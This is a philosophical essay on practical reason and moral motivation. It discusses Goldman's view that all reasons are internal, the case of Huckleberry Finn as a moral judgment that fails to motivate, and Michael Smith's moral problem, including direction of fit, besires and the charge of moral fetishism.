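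Goldman thinks that "desire" is a *cluster concept*. A typical desire combines a disposition to act with feelings and a positive evaluation. Together these features are sufficient for a typical desire, but none is necessary or sufficient alone. Nora's desire for tea is a clear case because she has all of them. The radio man has only the disposition to act, so there may be no definite answer to whether he wants to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss say that he does not.

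In *What desires are, and are not*, Goldman defends this account against Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder), who base desire on the brain's system for learning from rewards. A theory of this kind has the odd consequence that a creature could have desires even if it was by nature unable to move or feel. Goldman argues that Arpaly and Schroeder state neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire, and that their theory explains less than his. He also denies that they have neatly reduced desire to the workings of the brain, and adds that psychology can keep the concept without such a reduction.

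According to Goldman, a desire's evaluative component is crucial for reasons because it reflects how the desire relates to the person's other desires. When the tennis player judges that it would be good to have the racquet, she takes into account her plans to play and what she can afford. A desire that includes such a judgment is more likely to belong to a coherent set, and so more likely to give her a reason. An urge she does not endorse is more likely to be isolated or fleeting.

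Goldman thus agrees with Quinn and Scanlon that evaluation helps to show which desires provide reasons, but he denies that it does so by recognising objective value. He argues that their account is circular. It defines being rationally motivated as recognising value, recognising value as recognising a reason, and a reason as what motivates a rational person, so we learn only that to desire rationally is to desire as a rational person does.

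Buckland replies that some circles are informative and cites David Wiggins, who thinks that we may desire something because we think it good, while it is good because we are the kind of beings who desire it. The first "because" explains our desire, and the second helps to explain the thing's value. This view may be right, but it makes value depend partly on human desires, so it does not obviously support the objective value that Goldman rejects.

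Goldman has his own difficulty explaining what these evaluations mean. They cannot be correct judgments about objective value if there is none, and he doesn't want to say they merely express attitudes. He treats "good" in these judgments as a basic, indefinable concept, so it is hard to see what would make them true or false. Quinn's followers disagree about evaluation as well. Some compare desires to perceptual appearances of goodness, but *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* argues that Quinn's case supports a closer comparison with belief.

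### The depressed tennis player

Suppose the tennis player becomes depressed. She hears that the racquet she needs is on sale, feels nothing and stays at home. Goldman thinks depression can make people irrational by preventing them from acting on their strongest reasons. But he also holds that reasons depend on motivation, which depression tends to remove. If she has lost her motivation to play, how can she still have a reason to go to the shop?

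Goldman answers that she has lost only part of her motivation. Depression takes away her feelings about tennis and her disposition to act, but she still judges that playing would be good. This judgment was part of her original desire and remains in her motivational set, so she still has a reason to buy the racquet and is irrational not to act on it.

Goldman has to add that not every evaluation can provide reasons, since someone may sincerely agree that chess is a fine game without having any reason to play it. So he needs to explain which evaluations count as part of a person's motivations. In the player's case, he can point out that her judgment used to be part of a complete desire and presumably would be again if she recovered.

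Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, supports part of this picture by observing that depressed people sometimes lack motivation to pursue even their own desires. This suggests that a desire can persist when it no longer motivates someone, but it does not show that evaluation is the part that persists.

The harder case is a depressed player who also thinks that tennis is pointless. All three components of her desire are missing, so Goldman seems committed to saying that she has no reason to play, even though this is when her friends will most want to persuade her that she does. He could reply that her judgment reflects her illness and does not fit with her other concerns. That reply works if enough of those concerns remain. But if the depression has affected nearly everything she used to value, her bleak judgment may fit with what is left.

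### Against objective values

Goldman believes that external reasons would require *objective values*, which would determine what people ought to care about, whether or not they do. He gives three main arguments that there are no such values.

The first concerns motivation. If the sale matters to the player because she loves tennis, it is easy to see why learning about it moves her. It is much less clear why a value unconnected with anything she cares about should move her, or why she would be irrational if it did not. Thomas Nagel replies that objective values need not move people automatically, because they provide reasons to be moved, which people can recognise by stepping back from their own point of view. Goldman finds a property that demands concern from everyone at least as strange as one that automatically produces it. Saying that something is valuable does not explain why we should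 be concerned about it.

The second concerns knowledge. Goldman thinks people recognise a reason by seeing how an action would satisfy their desires. A believer in objective values might say that we know about them through the ordinary physical properties that realise them. But good meals, friendships and tennis matches have so little in common physically that Goldman doubts that any single property could explain our responses to all of them. The alternative is a special faculty for detecting value, which he finds mysterious.

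The third concerns quantity. Goldman argues that if values were objective, they would come in degrees, and greater value would provide stronger reasons. We would then all have to aim to produce as much value as possible. Almost nobody lives like that. People look after their own children and choose careers without supposing that this is how they could add the most value to the world.

We also could not measure amounts of objective value. A hot bath has a definite temperature whatever anyone thinks of it, but nobody knows how to compare the objective value of enjoying the bath with that of enjoying a painting. Even with pleasure, which seems the best candidate for something objectively good, we would have to decide how much value to subtract if someone takes pleasure in something cruel or does not deserve the pleasure. We can compare such things only by considering how much we care about them,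 and Goldman thinks we cannot set aside all our concerns at once to check these comparisons. Against Nagel, he writes that "the view from nowhere is the view of no one".

This last argument seems weaker than the other two. Objective values might be impossible to compare precisely, just as one person may in fact be kinder than another without being kinder by any exact amount. The claim that we ought to maximise whatever has value is also controversial. A defender of objective values could say that the right response to a friendship is to be loyal to it, not to produce as many friendships as possible.

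Several critics think Goldman considers too few alternatives. Sinclair complains that he ignores attempts, such as John Skorupski's, to defend external reasons without objective values of this metaphysical kind. Buckland objects, conversely, that someone could believe in objective values while accepting that all reasons are internal. Wiggins and John McDowell, for example, compare value to colour. A postbox really is red, although redness has to do with how things look to creatures with the right kind of vision, and values might likewise be real but depend on human responses. Goldman answers that if our responses determine which things have value, the view is subjectivist after all. Buckland, following Alan Thomas, denies this and argues that values may presuppose human interests and still help explain why people come to hold their moral beliefs.

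Joshua Gert accepts objective values and external reasons, but denies that rational people must be moved by every reason they are aware of. Goldman and many of his opponents assume that they must. Without that assumption, Goldman's first argument is much weaker, because an objective value would not have to move every rational person who recognised it. On Gert's view, a stranger's need might be a reason for the tennis player to give away the money she had saved for the racquet, but she could know about the need, keep the money and still be fully rational.

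Goldman insists that appeals to objective value would have no philosophical or practical point without some link to motivation. This seems too strong. On Gert's view, the stranger's need could make it rational for the player to give up something she wants without making it irrational for her to refuse. But this view does not help show that people who ignore such reasons are irrational, or answer Goldman's doubts about how we could know which external reasons exist.

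## Huckleberry Finn: Goldman on moral judgments that do not move

Goldman's theory of reasons leaves open whether a rational person can judge an act wrong and be indifferent to that judgment. His main example of such a person is Huck, from Mark Twain's 1884 novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. He is a white boy from Missouri who has run away from an abusive home. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery.

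### Two decisions about Jim

In chapter 16, the raft is nearing the place where Jim will be free, and Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He has grown up among people who treat slaves as ordinary property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and steal the children if he cannot buy them. Horrified, Huck resolves to go ashore and report him, and at once feels "light as a feather".

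As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls after him that he is the only friend Jim has. Huck feels sick, but tells himself he has to turn Jim in. Then two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, cannot get the words out, and says the man is white. To keep them away from the raft, he makes them believe that the man is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he is miserable, because he believes he has done wrong. But he reckons he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on.

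Huck faces the choice again in chapter 31, after a swindler has sold Jim for forty dollars. He writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. Then he remembers Jim standing Huck's watch so that Huck could go on sleeping, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He picks up the letter, trembling, says "All right, then, I'll *go* to hell", and tears it up.

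Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, introduced the first episode to philosophers as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By "sympathy" he means fellow-feeling, which he separates sharply from any judgment about what one ought to do. He points out that all the reasons Huck considers, such as what he owes Miss Watson and the property rights of the man who owns Jim's children, are on the side of conscience. Bennett finds only feelings on the other side, and he concludes that Huck does the right thing out of weakness of will.

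Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies and sometimes revise the principles. He does not recommend always following sympathy, because a mother who cannot bear to hand her screaming child to a doctor is also acting on sympathy and may be wrong to do so. Huck never thinks of testing or revising his principles, so he gives up on morality without it occurring to him that nobody can own Jim.

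### Goldman's argument

Goldman uses the case to argue against judgment internalism:

1. Huck sincerely judges that he morally ought to turn Jim in.
2. This judgment does not motivate him.
3. Huck is not irrational.
4. So rational people need not be motivated by their moral judgments.

Most philosophers resist the third step. If Huck is weak-willed, defenders of the weaker version of judgment internalism can treat him as they treat people with depression, and say that his judgment fails to move him because something has gone wrong.

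In *On Alan Goldman's "Philosophy and the Novel"*, Eldridge (2015) objects to the first step, arguing that turning Jim in is a bogus moral requirement invented by a slave-holding society. Goldman replies that Huck fully accepts this requirement. This is a good defense of the argument above, because judgment internalism applies to anyone who makes a moral judgment, and people can sincerely make false ones.

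### Is Huck weak-willed?

Goldman thinks that philosophers who call Huck weak-willed misunderstand both weakness of will and the emotions on which Huck acts. He argues that Huck would be irrational only if he defeated his own central concerns. Huck apparently does not, because nothing he gives up to protect Jim matters more to him than Jim does. Huck's moral outlook is incoherent, since he endorses a moral code that conflicts with his feelings, but Goldman denies that moral incoherence is irrational.

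According to Vidmar's (2015) review *Alan H. Goldman. Philosophy and the Novel*, Goldman thinks that Huck's feeling for Jim implies a belief that Jim ought to be helped, even if Huck is not conscious of it. On this view, Huck is responding to his friend's situation, not simply being overpowered by his feelings. He would look weaker if his sympathy were a blind impulse, like panic.

Chapter 16 does not fit this description very well. Huck tries to tell the men the truth and fails. He says he "warn't man enough", which is how people talk about their own weakness.

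Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, distinguishes two things that philosophers often call weakness of will. In the everyday sense, people are weak-willed if they abandon a resolution without good reason. *Akrasia*, a term from Aristotle, is acting against one's own judgment about what it would be best to do. Holton thinks Huck is plausibly weak-willed twice in the everyday sense. He promised Jim that he would never tell, then resolved to tell, and then dropped that resolution, all without learning anything that should have changed his mind. Dropping the resolution to tell was admirable, but it was still a lapse by the standards for keeping resolutions.

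Holton denies, however, that Huck is akratic. Twain read the episode aloud on a lecture tour that began in 1895, and in his reading copy he added that Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether [he] was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck no longer had a view about what was best, he could not have been acting against one.

This would help Goldman with the third step but undermine the first. If Huck no longer believed that he ought to turn Jim in when he lied to the men, he is not an example of someone whom a moral judgment fails to move. But in the published novel, Huck says that he returned to the raft knowing "very well" that he had done wrong. Holton suggests that "wrong" here may mean only what Huck's conscience calls wrong. That reading fits a monologue Twain wrote for the tour in 1896, in which Huck tells his conscience that it does not know right from wrong. It fits the novel less well,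 because there Huck then laments that he started too late to learn to do right.

Chapter 31 is a much better case for Goldman. Huck thinks for a minute, decides not to send the letter, and sticks to his decision, rather than trying to send it and failing. He changes his mind after vividly remembering what Jim has done for him, which Williams could count as deliberation through imagination. Huck also may not be acting against his overall judgment about what to do. Someone can judge that an act is morally wrong without judging that they should avoid it, all things considered, and Huck seems to decide to do wrong for Jim's sake.

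Chapter 31 is difficult for Goldman because Huck believes in everlasting fire and is terrified of it. If avoiding hell is one of his central concerns, he seems to defeat that concern when he tears up the letter, and so to be irrational by Goldman's own standard. Goldman doubts that reason requires people to care about their own future, but Huck does care about his. Goldman could say that Huck cares about Jim more. This is believable, but we cannot infer it from the torn letter alone. If people's choices always revealed their deepest concerns, nobody would ever be weak-willed. Huck's later behavior is better evidence, since he doesn't waver and immediately starts planning to free Jim.

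### A motive that loses

Even if Huck is perfectly rational, his judgment does seem to motivate him. He paddles off to report Jim and later writes the letter. If he is rational, he is a counterexample to the view that a moral judgment must outweigh every other motive, but Klocksiem notes that many philosophers find that view too strong. Most judgment internalists require only *some* motivation, and they would expect Huck to struggle when his moral judgment conflicts with love for a friend.

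Goldman could deny that the judgment itself motivates Huck. Huck is also afraid of hell, dreads what people in his home town would think of him, and does not want to be mean to Miss Watson. A motivational externalist can say that these further concerns explain the canoe trip and the letter. This may be right, but Huck has these concerns whenever he makes the judgment, so the novel doesn't show whether the judgment would motivate him without them.

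Goldman also appeals to what happens after the struggle. In William & Mary's *Goldman*, an article about his book on novels, he says Huck decides to wash his hands of morality and is "no longer going to be motivated at all by sincere moral judgment". Someone like that would be a real counterexample to the view that sincere moral judgments always motivate. After tearing up the letter, Huck still calls what he is about to do wickedness, and he sets about it without apparent reluctance.

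But Huck made much the same resolution in chapter 16, and by chapter 31 his conscience is "grinding" him again. In chapter 33, he complains that a person's conscience takes up more room than the rest of his insides, which suggests that his own still bothers him. When he is untroubled, he may simply have stopped thinking about the matter. He says he "shoved the whole thing out of my head".

Using Huck as the counterexample raises a more general problem. We believe his judgment is sincere largely because he feels guilt, fear, and relief when he decides to obey it, but these feelings are also signs that it moves him. If Huck said that helping Jim is wrong but felt nothing, a judgment internalist could reply that he was only repeating what adults had told him. Real people who appear to judge without being moved, such as some psychopaths, may therefore be better evidence than Huck.

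### Sympathy as moral motivation

So far, "moral motivation" has meant being moved by an explicit judgment about right and wrong. Goldman thinks Huck is morally motivated in a different sense, because he acts out of sympathy, a moral emotion. But Goldman denies that reason requires this kind of motivation either. The men hunting for runaways presumably feel no sympathy for Jim. They are callous, but they may know all the facts they need and pursue their own aims efficiently.

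Goldman then generalises. Normal people become morally motivated only through explicit moral judgments or moral emotions. Reason does not require them to be motivated by either, so it does not require moral motivation at all.

Huck's case cannot support the claim about emotions as it is meant to support the claim about judgments. Huck has sympathy, and a rational person who has a feeling is no evidence that rational people can lack it. To show that they can, Goldman needs a general view of emotions or an example of a rational person with no moral concern, which he discusses separately. Kantians would also dispute the claim that there are only two routes, since they think reason itself can move people to respect others.

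### Core moral judgments

Goldman wants to keep *expressivism*, the main form of noncognitivism, but his argument seems to threaten it. If every sincere moral judgment expresses an emotion, and emotions move people, it is hard to see how anyone could make such a judgment and be unmoved.

To solve this, Goldman distinguishes *core* moral judgments, which express emotions and so motivate, from other moral judgments. Huck's sympathetic sense that Jim ought to be helped seems to be a core judgment. His explicit belief that he ought to turn Jim in is not, because he has adopted it from the people around him. Expressivism can then be true of core judgments even though some other moral judgments do not motivate.

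An expressivist still has to explain what the other judgments mean. They may get their meaning from core judgments. Someone who dislikes wine can learn from critics which wines are good, and can sincerely call a bottle excellent without wanting any. But the practice of rating wines would not exist if nobody enjoyed wine. In the same way, people might learn to classify acts as wrong without having the emotions that gave the word its use.

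This is a reasonable way to limit expressivism, but judgment internalists can use the same distinction to argue that core judgments necessarily motivate and that only these are moral judgments in the full sense. Their dispute with Goldman would then be about whether judgments like Huck's also count. Goldman has a good case that they do, since Huck reasons from his judgment and condemns himself by it.

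It is less clear that Huck's explicit judgment belongs outside the core. He learned it from others, but people learn many of their emotional responses that way too. His belief that he is wronging Miss Watson comes with intense guilt, which is as much a moral emotion as sympathy. An expressivist could easily say that Huck has two core judgments, which express conflicting emotions. His case would then no longer be an example of a moral judgment that does not motivate.

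### Reasons Huck does not recognise

Most readers admire Huck for protecting Jim. According to Holton, Bennett's view makes this hard to explain, because it is unclear why we should think well of Huck if he acts on a mere feeling.

In 1999, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder described Huck's action as *inverse akrasia*, which means doing the right thing by acting against one's best judgment. They think Huck deserves credit, unlike someone who does this out of fear or habit, because he acts for good moral reasons without recognising them as such. He responds to what Jim is like and what Jim has done for him, both of which count in favour of helping. In a passage that Holton quotes, Arpaly insists that Huck does not believe "anywhere in his head" that he is doing right. Goldman, by contrast, thinks Huck unconsciously believes that Jim ought to be helped.

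Arpaly's account makes the third step of Goldman's argument more plausible. If the considerations for protecting Jim are better than those against it, it is not obvious that Huck would be more rational if he obeyed his conscience. Goldman can agree that Huck has good reasons to protect Jim, but he would add that Huck has them only because he cares about Jim.

Some philosophers deny that Huck can deserve praise on Arpaly's account. Zoë Johnson King argues that people who have no idea that they are doing a certain kind of act do it only by accident, and that such acts have no moral worth. Holton replies that cyclists turn left by first steering briefly to the right, so that the bicycle leans into the turn. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they do not do it by accident.

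Holton still doubts that Huck is much like the cyclist, since Huck notices what he is doing and agonises over it. He also doubts that people often act for moral reasons without being aware of it, because they like to think well of themselves and would usually notice a motive that reflects well on them. In his view, sympathy tends to produce moral beliefs directly, much as seeing something makes us believe that it is there. Huck would then have conflicting moral beliefs, which is closer to Goldman's picture than to Arpaly's.

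Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. But Holton points out that our admiration for Huck comes from many pages about his friendship with Jim, and we can't assume we would feel the same about a different boy.

Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, discusses James Montmarquet's related objection that Huck's action is not praiseworthy because he does not believe he should help Jim. Taylor replies that many everyday moral responses do not depend on any particular moral belief. This seems right about someone who pulls a child out of a pond without stopping to think. Huck is a harder case, because he believes that helping Jim is wrong. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that he could still deserve credit because a certain kind of feeling can present a consideration to him as a moral reason, even if he does not believe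 that it is one.

### The Kantian reply

Kantians can accept much of Goldman's description but reject his conclusion. Eldridge argues that Kantians claim reason requires people to have certain motives, whatever their society believes, not that every rational person will be moved by whatever he takes morality to be. On this view, Huck is partly responding, through his emotions, to a real requirement to respect another person's humanity. He falls short of full rationality because he also professes a code that violates that requirement.

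*Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) contains a bolder version of this reply. Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. According to the article, Huck meets this condition because he acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, roughly that we must never treat people merely as means.

The novel gives some support to the idea that Huck respects Jim, but little to the idea that he is committed to a general principle. Such a commitment ought to extend to people who are not his friends. When Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck sides with their owner, a man he has never met. In chapter 31, Huck thinks at first that it would be much better for Jim to be a slave at home, near his family, than among strangers. He objects to what is happening to Jim, but never to slavery itself. A Kantian can say that Huck's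 commitment is only partial, but affection for Jim explains the same behaviour more simply.

Eldridge's reply does not depend on this reading of Huck's motives. If reason requires respect for persons, it requires it of the slave hunters too, whether or not they care about Jim. Goldman's argument about Huck does not refute this, because he counts people as irrational only if they defeat their own concerns, and Kantians have a stricter standard. But Huck's case does not support the Kantian standard either. Kantians still have to explain what mistake the slave hunters make if they understand their situation and want nothing that Jim's freedom would give them.

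## The voter who changes sides: can a moral belief move someone by itself?

Huck believes he ought to report Jim, but sympathy stops him. Michael Smith's main example in *The Moral Problem* is a person whose motivation follows her moral judgment. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) describes her as a voter who has always supported the libertarian party until a friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, we would expect her to become motivated to vote for them.

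It matters that the discussion changes her basic values. If she had only learned that the social democrats would lower taxes, her existing desire for lower taxes could explain the switch. But her old political desires favoured the libertarians, so it is unclear where her new motivation comes from.

Noncognitivists have a simple explanation, since they think that her new judgment already expresses a desire. The puzzle is harder for anyone who thinks that moral judgments are beliefs. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, sets it out as three claims that seem to conflict:

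1. Moral judgments express beliefs about objective matters of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. What motivates people is always a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are separate states.

Noncognitivists such as A. J. Ayer reject the first claim, motivational externalists such as Philippa Foot reject the second, and John McDowell rejects the third. Smith accepts all three.

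### Four explanations of the switch

If the voter's new judgment is a belief, there are four main ways to explain why she now wants to vote differently:

- The belief moves her by itself, as Jonathan Dancy holds.
- The belief produces a new desire, which then moves her. This is Thomas Nagel's view.
- One state of mind is both the belief and the desire.
- The belief combines with a desire she had all along, to do whatever is right.

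Nagel points out that some desires result from others. For example, someone who finds the fridge empty wants to go shopping because she is hungry. He thinks that a belief about what there is reason to do can also produce a desire, without help from an earlier one. The voter then does want to vote for the social democrats, but saying so adds little to the explanation, because anyone who acts on purpose wants to do what she does.

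Russ Shafer-Landau, who also thinks that beliefs can motivate by themselves, gives the example of a law student. She believes that she wants to be a lawyer, but the course bores her, and she drops out after a summer as a carpenter shows her what she really enjoys. Shafer-Landau thinks that a false belief about her desires led her to enrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or may have wanted to please her parents. The voter's explanation of her switch wouldn't settle the question either. She would probably say that she switched because it was right, without mentioning a desire, but people are often poor judges of what moves them.

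Observation does not clearly favour the other side either. Two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one feels any inclination to give. Humeans infer that the one who gives also has a desire that the other lacks. Their opponents say that the two must differ in some other belief, or that a competing motive holds one of them back. It is hard to see what evidence could rule out either explanation.

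### Direction of fit

Smith's main argument for the Humean theory of motivation, first given in a 1987 article, relies on a difference in *direction of fit* between belief and desire that philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. Beliefs have to fit the world, whereas desires dispose people to make the world fit them. Suppose the voter believes that her polling card is in her coat pocket. If she finds the pocket empty, she will normally stop believing this. If she instead *wants* the card to be in her pocket and finds the pocket empty, she will normally still want it there, so she will look for the card and put it there.

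Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a motivating reason has a desire.

If this is right, the voter has a desire by the time she sets off for the polling station, but the argument does not show where that desire came from. Some Humeans hold that every new desire must derive from an earlier one, which would rule out Nagel's explanation. Smith's argument does not support that stronger claim, and Smith doesn't accept it. He thinks rationality requires anyone who believes an act is right to want to do it. The belief and the desire are still separate, because people who are not fully rational can have one without the other.

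Critics have attacked the argument at several points, including its test for telling beliefs from desires. The economist Amartya Sen has described how people adapt their preferences to hardship. If people in lasting poverty stop wanting things they realize they cannot have, their desires change to fit the facts, much as beliefs do. Smith could answer that he describes only how desires *tend* to behave. That reply is fair, but it makes the line between belief and desire less sharp than the metaphor suggests.

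Dancy objects that the voter is moved by a consideration, such as that the social democrats will house the homeless, and not by a state of her mind. Smith replies that people sometimes act with no such consideration in mind, as he himself does for about an hour after waking up. They also act on considerations that turn out to be false. Only psychological states are present every time, so he reserves the term "motivating reasons" for them. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concedes that, in a sense, the homeless do motivate her. She thinks about them, while her desire to help people in need stays in the background. This answers Dancy's point about what she has in mind, but a critic can still ask why the background state must be a desire and not a belief.

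T. M. Scanlon would say that whatever moves the voter must at least seem to her to count in favour of voting that way. If so, taking something to be a reason might motivate her in the way Humeans think desire does. Smith thinks Scanlon's claim is clearly false, since perverse people do things precisely because they know there are reasons against doing them. Such people are a good counterexample to the claim that every action is motivated by seeming reasons, but they do not show that the voter, who is not perverse, needs anything more than her belief to move her.

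### States that are both belief and desire

McDowell thinks a virtuous person's understanding of a situation guarantees the right motivation. Someone who seems to share her belief but remains unmoved does not see the situation as she does. On this view, the friend has given the voter a new understanding of what is at stake, and nobody with that understanding could be indifferent. In 1986, J. E. J. Altham coined *besire* for a state that is both belief-like and desire-like. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, stresses that a besire is a single state, not a belief and a desire that occur together.

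Direction of fit seems to make besires impossible, since a single state would have to change to fit the world, as a belief does, and also persist until the world changed, as a desire does. Margaret Little answers that the two directions can apply to different propositions. The voter believes that the social democrats *ought to* win and wants them to win. If they lose, her desire may persist, and so may her belief, because their defeat is no evidence that they ought to have lost, though a good argument against their policies would be.

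A harder problem is that people can lose the motivation to act on a moral judgment they still hold. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman works for the sick and poor for twenty years because she judges that she ought to. She then decides that she has done enough and loses her motivation, but she still makes the same judgment. If the judgment had been a besire, it is hard to see how the belief could have survived without the desire. McDowell could say that she no longer sees the sick as vividly as she did. That may be true, but it explains nothing unless we can recognise this change in how she sees them without checking whether she is still moved.

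Alex Gregory defends a simpler view in his 2021 book *Desire as Belief*. He argues that desires are normative beliefs, so wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. On this view, if the voter believes she has a reason to vote for the social democrats, she needs no further mental state to motivate her.

On this view, not every normative belief is a desire. Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, points out that if I judge that I ought to go to Sweden, I seem to be somewhat inclined to go, but I can judge that you ought to go while hoping that you neglect your duty and stay. Gregory uses this against noncognitivists who treat all normative judgments as desires. It is also a problem for any version of judgment internalism that covers judgments about other people. The voter might think that her brother ought to vote for the social democrats too,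 without caring whether he does.

In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer rejects both Gregory's view and the related view that to desire something is to believe it good. One general worry is that desires are much less sensitive to evidence than beliefs are. A smoker who becomes convinced that there is no reason to have another cigarette often still wants one. Gregory would have to say that she retains a belief that contradicts her considered view. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but it seems more accurate to say, as we ordinarily would, that she wants something she sees no reason to have.

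### Wanting to do whatever is right

Motivational externalists often explain why the voter's motivation follows her judgment by saying that she has a standing desire to do what is right. Smith argues that this explanation gives a distorted picture of a good person. His objection depends on a distinction between two ways of wanting to do what is right, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*.

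Suppose it is right to visit a lonely neighbour. Someone who wants to visit him for his own sake has a *de re* desire to do what is right, because visiting him is in fact right, even if she never thinks about rightness. Someone else's basic desire is *de dicto*. She wants to do whatever is right, and wants to visit him only because she believes it is right. If she stopped believing this, she would no longer want to visit him.

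According to Smith, *de re* desires cannot help the externalist explain the switch. Before the discussion, the voter wanted the libertarians to win, which she then believed to be right. If moral judgments do not necessarily motivate, she could have changed her judgment and still wanted them to win. A *de dicto* desire to do what is right would explain why her preference changed too, but then she would care about the people the social democrats would help only because of that desire. Smith thinks that good people care directly about things like justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. He calls caring directly only about rightness "a fetish or moral vice".

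He supports this with an example that Bernard Williams took from Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Williams thinks the man should be moved simply by the thought that she is his wife. If he also has to think that morality permits him to save her, he has "one thought too many". Smith's version of this man saves his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right.

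The two men have different faults. Williams's man can love his wife for her own sake and still pause to check that saving her is permitted. Smith's man has no independent desire to save her, which is much worse. Lillehammer adds that nobody in the drowning case changes his values, so we can learn little about the voter from it. A good husband already wants to save his wife. The voter has no existing attachment to social democracy, so it would not be strange if her concern for its aims were indirect at first.

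In *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, Howard (2021) gives an argument that rightness is the wrong thing to value. Calling someone tall means that he has enough height, but tallness does not itself have a height. Similarly, calling an act right means that the moral reasons for it are strong enough, but its rightness is not a further reason for it. Someone who values rightness for itself therefore values the measure instead of what it measures. This is plausible, but measures can matter in other ways. Someone who needs to reach the roof has good reason to care whether a ladder is tall enough, even if he doesn't value tallness for itself.

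### Why good people might need the standing desire

Externalists can reply that a good person may have other moral desires besides the desire to do what is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks that the desire to do what is right helps turn the voter's judgment into a desire to support particular policies, and that this new desire can later persist without the original one. The voter also doesn't have to think "because it is right", and may be thinking only about the homeless.

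Lillehammer describes people for whom a standing desire to do what is right is an advantage. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but just then she does not care about his feelings. That desire to do what is right stops her. A father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be odd to say that a better father would have had a direct desire to send his son to his death.

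People also need some motive to question their own values. In *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, Aboodi argues that good people sometimes need to re-examine even moral beliefs that do not rest on other moral beliefs, and that the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is useful for this. The voter seems to be an example. When her friend starts to criticise libertarianism, her attachment to libertarian aims gives her little reason to listen, but a desire to vote rightly gives her a good one. Smith could say that the voter cares about justice and wants to know what it requires. But if she is unsure whether justice, as she understands it, should settle her vote, she needs a more general concern.

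Zhang (2021) defends Smith by arguing that rightness is not a worthwhile goal, so people who are moved by it even in part are fetishists. This seems too harsh on the woman at the party. We might wish she had cared more about her husband that evening, but it is hard to see how she would be a better person without the desire that kept her from hurting him.

Even if Smith were right about fetishism, externalists could explain the switch without a standing desire. David Copp suggests that the voter may simply be disposed to form a direct desire to do whatever she comes to believe is right. Lillehammer likewise allows that a moral belief can cause such a desire, but denies that people are always irrational when it does not. Smith's principle implies, awkwardly, that it is irrational to be unmoved by one's moral judgment however bad the judgment is. So the voter's case does not clearly support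 judgment internalism, because externalists can also use Nagel's explanation of her switch. They need only add that the belief might not have produced a desire in someone equally rational.

### A third kind of desire

Howard thinks neither kind of desire is what we admire in the best people. A *de re* desire can be selfish. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, treats his customers honestly, which is right, but only because he wants a good reputation. And a person with a *de dicto* desire may be quite wrong about what is right.

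Howard's alternative comes from linguistics. Jules tastes a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce and starts to crave burgers like that. They are called "Big Kahuna" burgers, but he doesn't know the name and has no particular burger in mind. He still wants a Big Kahuna burger, because he wants any burger with the features that make it one. In the same way, someone might want to do acts of a certain kind because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right or having a particular act in mind. The shopkeeper has no such desire. Someone who does cares directly about things like fairness and honesty, so Smith's charge of fetishism does not apply.

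Such a person cannot pursue fairness whenever she sees it. Paulina Sliwa notes that a fair division of disputed land may be wrong because its effects would be catastrophic. Howard therefore requires that the combined strength of all the relevant features explain the person's desire.

This is an attractive description of a good person, but it does not explain the voter's switch very well. On Howard's definition, she has this third desire only if what she wants is in fact right. But if her friend had used a bad argument to persuade her of something false, we would still expect her motivation to follow her new judgment. Unlike a *de dicto* desire, the third desire would not explain that.

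### Smith's revision of 2024

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith hoped that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. He now thinks that his argument for this failed, but he still accepts the Humean theory of motivation. He also still holds that reason can criticise people for what they want for its own sake. His new argument begins with what makes someone good *as an agent*, in the sense in which a parasite is good as a parasite if it lives successfully off its host:

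1. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and does it robustly, so that he would still do it if circumstances were different.
2. He therefore needs self-control, the capacity to get himself to want most what he believes he has most reason to do.
3. Self-control is not enough, because his own later desires may conflict with his present ones, and other people may get in his way.
4. Agents would be more robust if they all wanted everyone to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and also wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity.
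5. So anyone who lacks these two desires falls short of the ideal and is open to rational criticism.

Smith concludes that everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere, regardless of what they want. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* equates these with moral reasons. Smith also concedes, as he did not in 1994, that other reasons depend on the desires people happen to have.

The last step is the most doubtful. Other people's desire not to interfere with me protects my agency, but my own desire not to interfere with them protects theirs. Smith replies that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. But having incompetent neighbours doesn't make something a worse parasite, and it is not clear why agents should be different.

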